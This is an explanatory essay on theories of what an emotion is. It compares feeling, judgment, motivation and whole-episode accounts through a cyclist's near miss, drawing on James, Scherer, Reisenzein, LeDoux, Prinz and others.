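# What an emotion is: one component, the whole episode, or the coordination among components

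## The five components and the three things "emotion" may name

Emotions, such as fear, anger, sadness and joy, are people's responses to events that matter to them. After more than a century of research, psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists still lack a common definition of emotion. The psychologist William James asked "What is an emotion?" in the title of an 1884 article. Kleinginna and Kleinginna (1981) surveyed more than a hundred definitions, and Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, thought it hopeless to keep counting them.

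In *Introduction to Volume I*, which opens a guide by 101 emotion theorists, Scarantino finds a long-standing consensus on the elements of emotions but no shared understanding of what emotions are. Researchers largely agree about the kinds of thing that happen when a person is afraid, but disagree about which of them is the fear.

A car swings out of a side road and misses a cyclist's front wheel by a few centimetres. Within a second or two, she judges that she is in danger, she feels an urge to brake, her heart races, her eyes widen and her jaw drops, and she feels afraid.

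Emotion researchers would call each of these five events a change in one component of an emotion. Klaus Scherer, a psychologist in Geneva, links each component to a function and a subsystem of the organism. The table shortens his list and adds the cyclist's changes in the last column.

| Component | Subsystem | Function | In the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (appraisal) | Information processing | Evaluating objects and events | She judges that she is in danger |
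| Motivational (action tendencies) | Executive | Preparing and directing action | She has an urge to brake |
| Somatic (bodily symptoms) | Support | Regulating the system | Her heart races |
| Motor (facial and vocal expression) | Action | Communicating reactions and intentions | Her face changes |
| Feeling (emotional experience) | Monitor | Monitoring her internal state and her dealings with the environment | She feels afraid |

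### What the components cover

The cyclist need not be able to put her judgment into words. Appraisal means evaluating how an event bears on one's goals, and on Scherer's account it happens very fast and at several levels, from the automatic to the conscious. Some researchers describe it with a single value, such as danger. Others break the danger down: the car matters to the cyclist's goals, it goes against them, and she can do little to control it. In *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, the Leuven psychologist Agnes Moors (2017) shows how the finer description is useful with appraisal theorists' prediction that an unwelcome event leads to fear when it is hard to control and to anger when it is easy to control. If the cyclist catches up with the driver at the next red light, her fear may well give way to anger.

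An action tendency is a readiness to act in a certain way, whether or not one acts. With a bus close behind her, the cyclist might keep pedalling even though her urge to brake was as strong as ever, and she would still have the action tendency. The everyday phrase "feels an urge" covers both this readiness, which belongs to the motivational component, and her awareness of it, which belongs to the feeling component.

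The braking is harder to place. Scherer's table lists only facial and vocal expression under the motor heading. Moors (2009), in *Theories of emotion causation*, also puts fight and flight there, and reports that some theorists treat behaviour as a consequence of the emotion. Others count spontaneous behaviour as part of the emotion and planned behaviour as a consequence. By that rule, the cyclist's emotion includes her snatch at the brake lever but not her decision to get off and walk.

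"Feeling" here always means conscious experience. Theorists disagree about its content. Some think the cyclist's experience consists of her awareness of the other components: the danger, the urge, the pounding in her chest. Others think fear has a further quality of its own. The raw experience is also different from experiencing it *as* fear, which she may do only a moment later.

The number of components varies between lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists six in its example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear, adding the focusing of attention to the five. A popular psychology textbook lists three, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and James McCosh listed four in 1880. The five also overlap. Moors (2022), in *Demarcation-Explanation Cycle Applied to Emotion Theories*, points out that many theorists treat feeling as the conscious part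 of the cognitive and motivational components, which would make it hardly a separate component. She also doubts that each component must have a function, since some theorists think that feelings have none. But the five-component list is so widespread that it is hard to discuss the field without it.

The table does not imply a fixed order either, since theorists disagree about whether the components come one after another and, if so, in which order. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) describes a continuous process in which a change in one component feeds back to the others. For example, the cyclist may notice her heart pounding and judge the road more dangerous than she did a second before.

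### Causes, parts and consequences

The cyclist's fear can be explained in two ways. A causal explanation describes how the fear came about: the car swung out, she saw it, and she took it for a danger. A constitutive explanation, as Moors defines it, specifies the components of an emotion and, ideally, how they fit together. Moors uses water as an example. People identify water as the clear, odourless fluid that runs in rivers and falls from the sky, and the constitutive explanation (which Moors called "structural" in 2017) links it to H2O. That link doesn't explain how water got into a cellar, which would take a causal explanation.

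Causes and components are easier to confuse in the case of emotions, because the same event can be treated as either. Many theorists who identify emotions with feelings or motivations treat the judgment of danger as a cause of the fear, while others treat it as part of the fear. Moors cites two metaphors from this second group. Phoebe Ellsworth compared appraisal to the eggs in a cake, which are part of the cake and do not cause it. Clore and Centerbar used an omelet to make a similar point about emotion and expression. These metaphors illustrate the position well but don't argue for it. Someone who thinks that fear is a feeling can reply that the judgment is more like the oven, which helps produce the cake but isn't part of it.

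One component of an emotion can cause the others, but it can't cause the whole emotion, which includes it. Scherer counts appraisal as a component and has it drive the other four. On his account, the cyclist's judgment causes the urge, the racing heart, the changed face and the feeling, but not the fear, because the judgment is part of the fear. A theorist who includes all five components in the emotion therefore has no component left to link the car to the fear. As Moors notes, any mechanism such a theorist describes operates within the emotion rather than leading up to it.

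The emotional episode is the whole sequence of events, from appraisal to behaviour and feeling (Moors starts it a moment earlier, with the stimulus). The emotion proper is whatever part or property of the episode a theorist identifies as the emotion. If a theorist includes everything, the two are the same; otherwise, the rest of the episode consists of the emotion's causes and consequences. Researchers do not always distinguish the two, since "emotion" is often shorthand for an emotional episode, as Moors and colleagues remark.

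### Which event is the fear?

Suppose several theorists have a perfect record of the cyclist's two seconds and agree on every event, when it happened and what caused it. They would still point to different things as the fear. A follower of James points to the cyclist's feeling of the changes in her body. Philosophers such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, who take emotions to be a special kind of cognition, point to the judgment. The behaviourist John Watson would have pointed to the bodily response. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda, at least in his 1986 book, points to the urge. Clore and Centerbar point to all of these events together.

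A better heart monitor would not settle the disagreement between the theorists in this thought experiment, because none of them is mistaken about the heart and they would all accept the same causal story. In real disputes, theorists also disagree about facts. James, for example, claimed that the bodily changes follow directly on the perception of the event and that the emotion is the feeling of those changes, and an experiment might count against the order he proposed. The thought experiment holds such facts fixed to show that a disagreement would remain.

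The remaining disagreement is partly about what the word "emotion" should name, but the choice determines whether someone has an emotion when a component is missing. The cyclist might brake hard, with a racing heart and a look of alarm, but feel nothing until she gets home and sits down. She was afraid on the road if fear is the urge to get out of danger, but not if fear is the feeling. Some theorists don't require feeling because they want to allow for emotions that a person denies or represses, as when somebody shouts "I am not angry!"

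Scherer thinks that James confused two questions, asking what an emotion is when he meant "What is a feeling?", and that this confusion led to more than a century of debate. James's own words give this reading some support. Sander, in *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions*, quotes James's 1894 description of his theory as one of "emotional consciousness", which sounds like a theory of one component. But someone who holds that emotions and feelings are identical has not confused them, so Scherer's criticism holds only if an emotion is more than a feeling, which is the point in dispute.

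Most answers to the question of what "fear" names in the cyclist's case come down to one of these:

- The fear is a single component of the episode, usually the feeling, and the other components are its causes or consequences.
- The fear is the whole episode: judgment, urge, racing heart, changed face and feeling together.
- The fear is the synchronization of the components, that is, the way they change together in response to the car.

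Theorists don't all fit neatly into these three groups. Carroll Izard included every component except the cognitive one, and Clore and Ortony once suggested that any two components are enough if they occur at the same time. Even specialists find Frijda hard to place. In 2009 Moors read his 1986 book as equating emotions with states of action readiness, and in 2017 as equating them with action readiness plus experience. Scherer's definition includes as much as any whole-episode theorist's, but it also requires that the changes in all or most of the subsystems be synchronized.

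An example from Frijda, retold by Moors, shows why one might want such a demand. A piece of soap slips through your fingers in the shower. Your action tendency shifts, you feel it, your body responds, and you grope for the soap. Every component is present, yet few people would call this an emotion. So having all the components is not enough to make an episode an emotion. Those who identify emotion with one component, such as a feeling or an urge, face the same problem, because the slipping soap produces both.

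Theorists have proposed several extra conditions to exclude cases like the bar of soap from emotion. The event might have to bear on a central goal, which a bar of soap seldom does. The experience might have to be pleasant or unpleasant. Or the components might have to be coordinated and synchronized. The first condition concerns the content of the appraisal, and the second concerns the content of the feeling. Only synchronization concerns the relation among the components, which is why some theorists may see it as what makes an episode emotional.

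### Two meanings of "componential"

Many researchers call their theories "componential" or "multicomponential", but the label is ambiguous about what an emotion is. It can mean that several components typically occur in an emotional episode, which James could have accepted while still holding that the emotion is the feeling. It can also mean that the emotion is made up of those components, which he would have had to deny.

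The weaker claim is the more popular one. Sander reports that when Kleinginna and Kleinginna sorted the definitions they had collected into eleven categories, the largest was "multiaspect", with 32 definitions. He compares three current theories to show how widespread the agreement is. Matsumoto and Ekman, who hold that evolution has equipped people with a set of basic emotions, define an emotion as a coordinated group of responses. Scherer's definition is similar but also includes the appraisal. James Russell, who thinks that people construct emotions out of more general ingredients, writes of the components of an emotional *episode*, the associations among them, and a further process that categorises the pattern as a specific emotion. All these theorists mention components, but they do not all say that the components make up the emotion.

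Dukes and Sander (2024), in *Affectivism and the Emotional Elephant*, hope that a componential approach can reconcile the rival theories. They argue that each major theory accepts all the components but centres on one: appraisal theories on cognition, basic emotion theory on expression, constructionist theories on feeling, motivational theories on action tendencies, and bodily theories on autonomic activity. The theorists are like the blind men in the parable who each touch one part of an elephant and argue about what the animal is. This is a good reason to measure more than the cyclist's heart rate, but it doesn't settle what her fear is. The parable assumes that the emotion is the whole rather than one of its parts, and James and Scherer disagree about that.

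## The view that an emotion is a single component

A theorist who identifies an emotion with one part of the episode has to show that this part belongs to the emotion and, what is easier to overlook, that the other parts do not. Showing that one component seems indispensable is not enough to exclude the others, because they may seem indispensable too. For example, it is hard to imagine fear without any feeling, but it is also hard to imagine fear without any sense of danger.

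Those who hold that an emotion is a single component usually identify it with feeling. People use "emotion" and "feeling" more or less interchangeably in everyday speech, and William James gave the best-known defence of the view that emotions are feelings.

### James's subtraction argument

James, in *What is an Emotion?*, presents a thought experiment as the vital point of his whole theory. Applied to the cyclist and the car, it goes like this:

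1. Imagine the cyclist's fear at full strength.
2. Take away all her feelings of what her body is doing: the quickened heartbeat, the shallow breathing, the trembling lips, the weak limbs, the gooseflesh, the stirring in her stomach.
3. Look at what remains in her mind. James finds only a "cold and neutral state of intellectual perception": a car came close, and it could have hurt her.
4. Nothing remains that the fear could consist of, so it must have consisted of the bodily feelings.

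James gets the same result with other emotions. Without the flushed face and clenched teeth, all that remains of rage is a cool judgment that somebody deserves punishment. Grief without the tears and the pang in the breastbone is only the knowledge that something deplorable has happened. James limits this claim to human beings and to what he calls the standard emotions, which have a distinct bodily expression. He does not think an emotion without a body is a contradiction.

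Step 3 relies on introspection, and James admits that although most of the people he asked agreed with him, some insisted that they did not. Others said that the task was impossible, because they always laugh when they see something funny. James answers that he is asking them only to subtract the laughter in thought, not to stop laughing. That is a fair answer to the people who misunderstood him, but it doesn't answer those who tried the subtraction and found something left over. James thinks that everyone who understands the problem will agree with him, which makes it hard for anyone to count as a genuine dissenter.

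Step 4 is a bigger problem. If the fear disappears along with the bodily feelings, then fear requires bodily feelings, but it may also include something else, just as a bicycle needs wheels to be ridden but has other parts too.

James describes cases that might close this gap. He writes that some asylum patients feel dread with nothing to dread. They can't draw a deep breath, their heart flutters, they want to crouch and sit still, and, on his account, the dread is their feeling of all this together. A friend who suffered from such attacks told him that the dread left as soon as he managed to breathe deeply and stand upright. If bodily feelings are enough for dread on their own, the judgment of danger is no part of it. But a man who can't get his breath may well think that something terrible is happening to him, so the judgment may have been there too.

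James also describes the opposite case, in which an expert critic sees that a piece of music is exactly right but feels no thrill. He concludes that the perception of rightness and the emotional flush are two different things. He is right, but this doesn't count against a theorist who treats both as parts of the emotion, because such a theorist never claimed that the perception was enough by itself.

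In his thought experiment, James subtracts the "impulse to vigorous action" from rage, as well as the red face. Someone who thinks that rage *is* this impulse could accept the whole thought experiment and say that James removed the rage itself when he removed the impulse.

James said that a patient who had no sensation anywhere in or on the body, but still had strong emotions, would "completely overthrow" his case. He wrote to a doctor who had described a somewhat similar patient and learned that the man was placid and went quietly about his farm work, but James conceded that this proved nothing.

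### Two modern feeling theories

The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein also identifies emotions with feelings, but not with bodily feelings. In *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?* (2012), he explains emotions in terms of beliefs and desires. On his account, the cyclist is afraid of being hit because she wants not to be hit and thinks she might be. If she expects the car to hit her and then sees that it has missed, she is relieved.

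Reisenzein proposes that two unconscious mechanisms compare each new belief with a person's existing desires and beliefs. When they detect a match or a mismatch, they produce a signal that the person normally experiences as pleasure, displeasure, surprise, hope or fear. The signal is more like a sensation than a thought, and it doesn't represent the car. Reisenzein identifies the emotion with this signal because beliefs and desires cause it, and it then helps to cause the experience, the shift of attention, the braking, the alarmed face and the racing heart.

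Reisenzein argues that a signal is needed because beliefs and desires alone can't account for how emotions feel. Beliefs are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and a desire can have the opposite quality to the emotion it leads to. Wanting to avoid a collision is unpleasant if it feels like anything, but relief at having avoided one is pleasant.

Beliefs and desires also cannot account for how strong emotions are. A traveller's fear of missing a connecting flight grows with how likely she thinks it is and how much she minds. Her fear has a single strength, although her belief and desire each have their own. Belief also cannot get stronger than certainty, yet people can be certain of two pieces of good news and much happier about one of them. A single feeling that both belief and desire influence would explain all this.

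The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux bases his feeling theory on the study of the brain. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, define fear as the conscious feeling one has when in danger. They think this feeling comes from the same general cognitive networks in the cortex that make people aware of what they see. Fear differs in the input to these networks, which includes an interpretation of the situation as dangerous. A different set of circuits, centred on the amygdala, controls the body's defences. Activity in these circuits contributes to the fear but is not itself the fear.

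In all three theories, the cyclist's appraisal is a cause of her fear. They differ over her behaviour and her racing heart. Reisenzein treats both as consequences of the fear, which is also the common-sense view. LeDoux and Brown assign them to separate circuits that can work whether or not she feels anything. James puts them before the fear. He thinks a person is afraid because she trembles, and so he counts as causes of emotion much of what other theorists call its effects.

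### Why leave the appraisal out?

Fear and anger seem to differ in what a person thinks has happened, and many theorists conclude that the thought must be part of the emotion. Reisenzein replies with the example of sunburn, an inflammation of the skin caused by too much sun. The sun is part of the definition and distinguishes sunburn from other inflammations, but it is not part of the inflammation. In the same way, happiness could be the pleasure that results from believing that a wish has come true. The belief would then be part of the *concept* of happiness without being part of the happiness.

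Reisenzein accepts that, on his view, happiness and pride might feel exactly the same, and people might tell them apart only by their causes. Many people would say that pride has its own feel, but they might be noticing the thoughts that accompany it.

A harder objection is that emotions are about things, as when the cyclist is afraid of the car. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this is the main objection to feeling theories, because a feeling either isn't about anything or, if it is a feeling of bodily changes, is about the body. *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026) attributes much of the controversy over whether emotions need objects to the word "object", which can be defined widely enough to include sensations from within the body. On that definition, even euphoria has an object. But the wider definition doesn't answer the objection to James's theory, because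 the cyclist is afraid of the car and not of her heartbeat.

Reisenzein responds by denying that emotions are really about anything. When the mechanism produces a feeling, it also directs attention to the belief responsible, so the cyclist feels bad and thinks of the car at the same moment. The feeling therefore seems to her to be about the car. He admits that his view goes against both ordinary language and first impressions, and he thinks anyone who holds the theory may have to accept this drawback.

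He also argues that including beliefs and desires makes things worse. Oscar wants to go to a party, learns that he isn't invited, and is sad. The object of his belief is that he is not invited, and the object of his desire is that he is invited. If both were parts of his sadness, he would be sad about two contradictory things, but he is sad only about not being invited.

Timing is another difficulty for the view that joy includes a wish. A wish normally ends when a person learns that it has come true, perhaps within 300 milliseconds. If the wish were part of the joy, the joy should end then too, but it usually lasts longer. A defender of this view could reply that people take longer to give up fulfilled wishes, and Reisenzein knows of no firm data that would settle the matter.

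These arguments count against including desires and earlier beliefs, but not against including the newest belief, which has the right object and is still there while the emotion lasts. Reisenzein sees this and considers a compromise in which the emotion is a thought "tinged" with feeling. He still prefers the signal alone, because it produces both the experience and the bodily effects. This reason is much narrower than those he gives for excluding desires.

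### Emotion as evaluation or motivation

Philosophers such as Solomon and Nussbaum equate emotions with judgments. Their view easily explains how an emotion can be about the car, because a judgment is always about something. It also easily distinguishes fear from anger, because different judgments make different emotions.

The theory has trouble explaining why people fear things they know to be harmless. If it were right, someone who fears a spider while judging it safe would be contradicting herself, but her fear, though perhaps irrational, doesn't seem that irrational. Judgments of danger also seem to require a concept of danger, which babies and mice may not have. For such reasons, Christine Tappolet and others treat emotions as more like perceptions. On this view, the cyclist perceives the danger much as she perceives the colour of the car, and she could go on perceiving it even if she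 knew she was safe, as people do with visual illusions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that fear differs from perception in that people can ask for reasons for it, but not, it seems, for seeing red.

One objection to judgment and perceptual theories is that they leave out the feeling. A road engineer can judge a junction dangerous without being afraid of it. To distinguish his judgment from a frightened cyclist's, the judgment theorist has to add something, such as a feeling or an urge, and then the emotion is no longer just a judgment. Perceptual theorists can say that perceptions come with their own feelings, but that makes the feeling part of the emotion.

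Other theorists equate emotions with motivation. On Frijda's 1986 account, fear is a readiness to protect oneself, and it differs from other motives in its urgency, since it interrupts whatever the person is doing. This explains why people act so rashly when they are emotional, which the other views do not explain well. Emotions without an obvious action are difficult cases for this view. A runner who wins a race may feel joy without wanting to do anything in particular, sadness tends to make people do less, and regret concerns a past that nobody can change. Frijda and Scarantino reply that the goal can be very general, so that joy is a readiness to engage with the world and sadness is a readiness not to. It is unclear whether this reply works for regret.

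Motivation theorists also find it hard to exclude appraisal from their account of emotion. Fear and disgust both make people avoid things. Distinguishing them by what they protect against, danger or contamination, seems to require that the person represent the thing as dangerous or contaminated. Fear can also be mistaken. If a feared dog turns out to be harmless, the fear should go, whereas people have no reason to drop a desire just because it is unfulfilled. Scarantino accepts that emotions both represent the world and aim to change it, which makes his view something of a hybrid.

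Defenders of both rival views could use Reisenzein's sunburn analogy. A motivation theorist could define fear as the urge that results from a judgment of danger, without making the judgment part of the fear, as he does with feeling. The choice between feeling and urge then depends on which features of emotions are most important to explain. Reisenzein proposes to compare definitions by how well they explain accepted properties of emotions. His examples include felt quality and intensity but not impulsiveness, and a different list might have favoured a different component.

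### Emotions that nobody feels

If an emotion is a conscious experience, nobody can have an emotion without experiencing it. Several findings seem to count against this. LeDoux and Brown cite studies in which researchers showed people threatening images that they could not consciously see. The participants' amygdalas became active and their bodies responded, but they reported no fear, even when explicitly told to introspect. Patients with blindsight, who cannot consciously see things in part of their visual field, respond to threats there in the same way. Damage to the amygdala, by contrast, interferes with bodily responses to threats but not with the experience of fear.

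These results are a problem for James, who claimed that people feel every bodily change the moment it occurs, "acutely or obscurely", because here people seem to undergo such changes without feeling afraid. He could say that they feel the changes very obscurely. The amygdala patients are harder for him to explain, because they feel fear even though their bodies respond less, but their condition is far from the complete loss of bodily sensation he asked for.

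LeDoux says that the people who saw nothing were not unconsciously afraid, but for years he would have put it differently. In Nautilus' *Feelings* (2017), he recalls that from the mid-1980s he used "emotion" for non-conscious brain states that connect a stimulus to a response, and "feeling" for the experience that arises from them. He came to find this awkward. He now thinks the word "emotion" is so closely tied to conscious feeling that any other use invites confusion. All organisms, including the bacteria in the human gut, also detect danger and respond to it, and he sees no sense in calling that emotional. So he now writes of "defensive behaviour" instead of "fear behaviour" and treats "emotion" and "feeling" as synonyms.

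LeDoux already distinguished the unconscious response from the experience in his old terminology. The experiments are good evidence that different brain processes produce the two, but they are consistent with both the old and new terminology. He changed his terminology mostly to avoid confusion.

Feeling theorists can respond to the man who shouts "I am not angry!" in several ways. They can follow LeDoux and say that his body is ready for a fight but he is not angry unless he feels angry. This is consistent, but it means that he may be telling the truth. They can also say that he feels angry but cannot report it. The philosopher Ned Block argues that people can have experiences they cannot access, but LeDoux and Brown reject the idea, partly because such experiences would be hard to verify.

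The third option comes from a footnote in which Reisenzein allows the signal to stay unconscious, for example when it is very weak. The man's anger would then be a real emotion that he doesn't feel. This seems to me the most natural description of the case, but it gives up the strict feeling view, because the emotion is now what normally produces a feeling.

LeDoux's version has a further problem. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) quotes his claim, written with Hofmann, that the feeling is "the essence of an emotion" and that verbal reports are the only reliable way to assess it. Infants, animals and people who have lost their speech cannot give such reports. According to a 2026 review of LeDoux's latest book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, his view implies that infants and animals cannot feel fear, because without the word "fear" they can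 feel aroused but not afraid. Other feeling theorists need not agree with him. James thought that any child would be frightened by a charging elephant, even a child who had never come across elephants before.

### Did James ask the wrong question?

James's method lends some support to Scherer's charge that he mistook a question about feelings for one about emotions. James subtracts bodily feelings from "our consciousness" of an emotion. If the cyclist's fear includes something she isn't conscious of, such as an unnoticed readiness to brake, the subtraction won't remove it, and she won't find it in what remains. The thought experiment can therefore show at most what the *feeling* of fear consists of. To reach a conclusion about fear itself, James also needs the premise that fear has no unconscious parts, which he seems to take for granted.

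LeDoux's deliberate change of terminology shows that someone can hold that premise without being confused. Reisenzein thinks that a definition of emotion is a hypothesis about what emotions are, just as "water is H2O" is a hypothesis about water. He takes Scherer to be trying instead to get researchers to agree on how to use the word "emotion". Such an agreement might be very useful, but Scherer proposed it a century after James wrote, so James can hardly have been mistaken in not following it.

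Sander suggests a way to resolve most of the old dispute over whether bodily changes are causes or consequences of emotion. If James's theory is about the feeling component, then bodily changes may help to determine the feeling without causing the rest of the emotion. This keeps much of what James said about the body, but it won't satisfy a committed feeling theorist, because it assumes that the emotion has other components.

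### What parsimony buys and what it costs

The feeling theorist can say, as most people would, that the cyclist was afraid *because* she thought the car would hit her, which is harder to say if the thought is part of the fear. The feeling theorist also doesn't have to explain how several components become one emotion. Castelfranchi and Miceli, for instance, propose that belief, desire and feeling fuse into a single experience, as three lines become a triangle. Reisenzein objects that psychologists have studied such fusion almost entirely in perception, and that he finds no such compound when he introspects. When a wish of his comes true, he notices first the thought that it has come true and then a surge of pleasure.

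A drawback of this view is that much of what people ordinarily say about emotions is about their causes. The cyclist's fear is not about the car, at least for Reisenzein, and pride in itself may be no different from happiness. Reisenzein may also have to accept that the slipping bar of soap produces a tiny emotion, such as a moment of surprise, an idea many people would find absurd.

The theory is also less simple than the definition. Reisenzein doesn't count beliefs and desires as part of fear, but he has to mention them to say which feelings are fear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Redefining Fear* reports that LeDoux compares fear to a soup whose ingredients include arousal, feedback from the body, attention and memory, with working memory as the spoon that stirs them. Feeling theorists include less in the word "fear" than other theorists do, but they have just as much to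 explain about the cyclist's two seconds.

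## The view that an emotion is the whole episode

A feeling theorist has to mention the cyclist's judgment of danger to explain her fear, but doesn't count the judgment as part of the fear. Many researchers find it more natural to include the judgment, along with the urge and the racing heart. Clore and Centerbar compare an emotion to an omelet, and Ellsworth compares it to a cake. Both analogies appeal to this intuition, since people don't single out the eggs or the flour as the real cake.

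Jesse Prinz (2004), in *Gut Reactions*, calls accounts that try to include every component "encompassing theories". He rejects them but finds their motive reasonable, because emotional episodes are complicated and singling out one part may hide that. In one of his examples, a woman realises that she has won a coveted prize. Her face flushes, she wants to leap, she remembers earlier successes, and she feels a tingle. If she says later that she was elated, she doesn't seem to mean just one of these things.

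Leaving a component out also looks arbitrary. For every obvious part of an episode, Prinz finds a theory that equates emotion with that part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of emotion into those about experience, evaluation and motivation, and finds some truth in all three traditions but no theory that is clearly safe from counterexamples. An encompassing theory can include all three components, so that the judgment explains what the fear is about, the urge explains why frightened people act rashly, and the feeling explains why fear is unpleasant. But this is a better reason to study all the components than to identify the emotion with all of them together.

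Ordinary opinion doesn't clearly support the view that an emotion is the whole episode. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked people from different walks of life to rank the components of emotion by importance. According to Prinz, every group put feelings first except a group of philosophy students, who put thoughts first. This suggests that most people don't consider the components equally important. It doesn't refute encompassing theories, because people can think feelings matter most and still count the other components as part of the emotion.

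### Which components does an emotion need?

Real episodes often lack some components, so anyone who defines an emotion as the whole episode has to say how much of it can be missing. Prinz calls this the Problem of Parts: which components could we take away, one at a time, without losing the emotion?

On the strictest version of this view, an emotion must include all the components. A less strict version requires one particular component and lets the others vary. For Frijda, that component is a felt action tendency, although this counts as two on the five-component list, the urge and the feeling. Clore and Ortony suggest the least strict version, in which any two components are enough if they occur together.

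These rules differ greatly in how many cases they count as emotions. Five components can be present or absent in 32 combinations, including the one in which all are absent. The table shows how many of these combinations each rule counts as an emotion, and what the rule implies about two people. One is the cyclist who brakes in alarm but feels nothing until she gets home. The other is Nick, an example from Goffin and Viera's *Emotions in time*, who is afraid of spiders and sees one after taking a drug that stops his heart from speeding up.

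| Rule | Combinations that count | Is the cyclist afraid on the road? | Is Nick afraid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five components | 1 | No | No |
| An urge and the feeling of it | 8 | No | Yes |
| Any two components at once | 26 | Yes | Yes |

The strict rule seems wrong about Nick, since few people would expect a heart drug to remove his fear of spiders. Its defenders could reply that Nick still has the somatic component, because that component includes brain activity, as it does on Moors's list. But Moors also cites the psychologist Gerrod Parrott's remark that all mental activity has a basis in the brain. If any brain activity counts, the somatic component can never be missing, so requiring it excludes nothing.

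Requiring a felt urge avoids this trouble but brings back the difficulties with regret and with the happy runner who doesn't want to do anything in particular. It also leaves unclear why the optional components belong to the emotion at all, since someone who thinks that fear *is* the felt urge can agree that a racing heart often comes with it. Reisenzein and Döring (2009), in *10 Perspectives on Emotional Experience*, note that even theorists who don't equate emotion with experience, such as Frijda and Scherer, usually treat experience as an essential aspect of emotion. So if theorists had to agree on one indispensable component, it would probably be the feeling, and they would be close to the feeling theory again.

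Clore and Ortony's rule handles incomplete episodes best, but it counts too many states as emotions. Someone who runs upstairs to answer the phone has a pounding heart and an urge to get to the top, which is enough to qualify. Thirst also qualifies, because it is an urge to drink that people can feel. If feelings are just the conscious part of the other components, as many theorists think, then every conscious urge counts as both an urge and a feeling. The rule also allows two people to be afraid without sharing any component of fear. One might judge that he is in danger and feel afraid, while the other has only the urge to flee and a racing heart.

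Some philosophers accept this last consequence. George Pitcher held that emotions can contain beliefs, dispositions to behave and feelings, but that none of these is necessary. Jon Elster held a similar view and suspected that emotions may not be a natural kind, a class that exists in nature and not just in the way people sort things. This position is consistent, but it makes any required number of components look like a convention, with no clear reason to require two rather than three.

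None of these rules excludes Frijda's bar of soap, which produces all five components, because a minimum number of components can only rule out episodes that have too few.

One experiment seems to show that at least two components are necessary. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer thought that an emotion consists of bodily arousal and an interpretation of that arousal. In 1962 they gave people an injection and told them it was a vitamin that might improve eyesight. It was really adrenaline, which makes the heart race and breathing heavier. They warned some participants about these effects but not others, and asked them all to wait twenty minutes for an eye test.

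Some participants spent the wait filling in a questionnaire that became steadily more insulting. Its last question asked how many men their mother had had affairs with, and the lowest answer available was "4 and under". An actor in the room grumbled about the questions, tore up his copy and stormed out. Other participants got no questionnaire, and their actor made paper aeroplanes and played with hula hoops. Those who had not been warned about the adrenaline's effects grew angry alongside the first actor and joined in the fun with the second. Those who knew why their hearts were racing showed little emotion with either.

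As Prinz tells it, the two researchers concluded that the same arousal can become anger, euphoria or a mere side effect, depending on how people interpret it. If that's right, arousal alone is not enough for an emotion. But the interpretation might be a necessary cause of the emotion rather than part of it, as the sun is a necessary cause of sunburn. Reisenzein uses this comparison, and Prinz credits it to the philosopher Robert Gordon. Prinz reads the appraisal theorists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus as saying that an emotion always requires an appraisal but doesn't contain it. Showing that an emotion doesn't occur without a component can't distinguish this view from an encompassing one.

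### What makes many components one emotion?

While the cyclist is afraid, she is also digesting her lunch, humming a tune and smelling the rain. A theorist who says her fear includes her racing heart has to explain why it doesn't include the humming. Prinz calls this the Problem of Plenty: if an emotion has many essential parts, what makes them a coherent whole?

One solution is to deny that the components are separate parts. Aristotle described anger as a distressing desire for revenge, so that a single state is unpleasant, a desire and an impulse to act. He also thought it was realised in boiling blood around the heart. Prinz finds theories like this the most elegant, because they don't need to explain what unites the components. But this solution works only for components that can't occur without each other, and Nick's drug separates his heart rate from the rest of his fear.

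Other theorists accept that the components are separate but treat one of them as holding the others together. For Frijda this is the action tendency, and for Lazarus it is appraisal. Scherer instead looks to the synchronization of the components. Prinz points out that looking for a component that holds the others together leads back to the Problem of Parts, because it means deciding which component matters most. A single-component theorist will also ask why that component isn't simply the emotion, with the others as its effects.

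Prinz concludes roughly this, and he takes the single state to be a perception of bodily changes. He thinks the cyclist's fear is her perception of what her body is doing, and that this perception also represents the danger she is in. On his view, the fear has many effects but not many parts. He admits, however, that he hasn't shown that the Problem of Plenty can't be answered.

Goffin and Viera take up a narrower version of the problem, about how emotions *feel*. When Nick sees the spider, he is struck with fear, rather than noticing a tense body, an urge to move and a thought about danger as three unrelated experiences. Some theorists think this unity needs no special explanation. Moors suggests that an emotional experience is just the sum of the components that become conscious. According to *The Irreducibility of Emotional Phenomenology*, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel thinks that an experience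 is emotional if it combines bodily sensations, pleasure or pain, motivation and thought, and that the particular combination determines which emotion it is.

Goffin and Viera object that adding experiences together doesn't unite them. Nick also hears cars and smells coffee while he is afraid, but the smell of coffee isn't part of his fear. They propose that he experiences certain changes both as happening at the same time and as a single effect of the spider. He doesn't experience the smell of coffee as an effect of the spider, so his fear doesn't include it.

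Their evidence comes from experiments on how people perceive time. In one, participants pressed a button, and a light flashed about 35 milliseconds later. The experimenters then lengthened the delay to about 135 milliseconds, and after many trials it seemed shorter than it had at first. When the experimenters went back to 35 milliseconds, the flash seemed to come before the button press. In another, viewers watched three squares in a row. The first moved until it touched the second, and then the third set off before the second did. Viewers reliably reported that the second square had moved before the third, which is what they would expect if each square had pushed the next.

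So people's sense of when things happen depends partly on what they think caused what. This plausibly also applies to a racing heart and an urge to run, but these experiments used flashes and squares and did not involve fear.

The theory also has to exclude effects of the spider that aren't part of the fear, such as a thought Nick might have that he should buy a brighter light bulb. Goffin and Viera reply that a cause can have several separate effects, as when a billiard ball hits two others and sends them in different directions. The parts of fear tend to occur together, whereas thoughts about light bulbs come and go independently, so Nick's mind groups only the parts of fear into one event. This is a sensible answer, but it relies heavily on the statistical pattern, and they allow in a footnote that such a pattern might unite the components even if Nick had no sense of what caused them.

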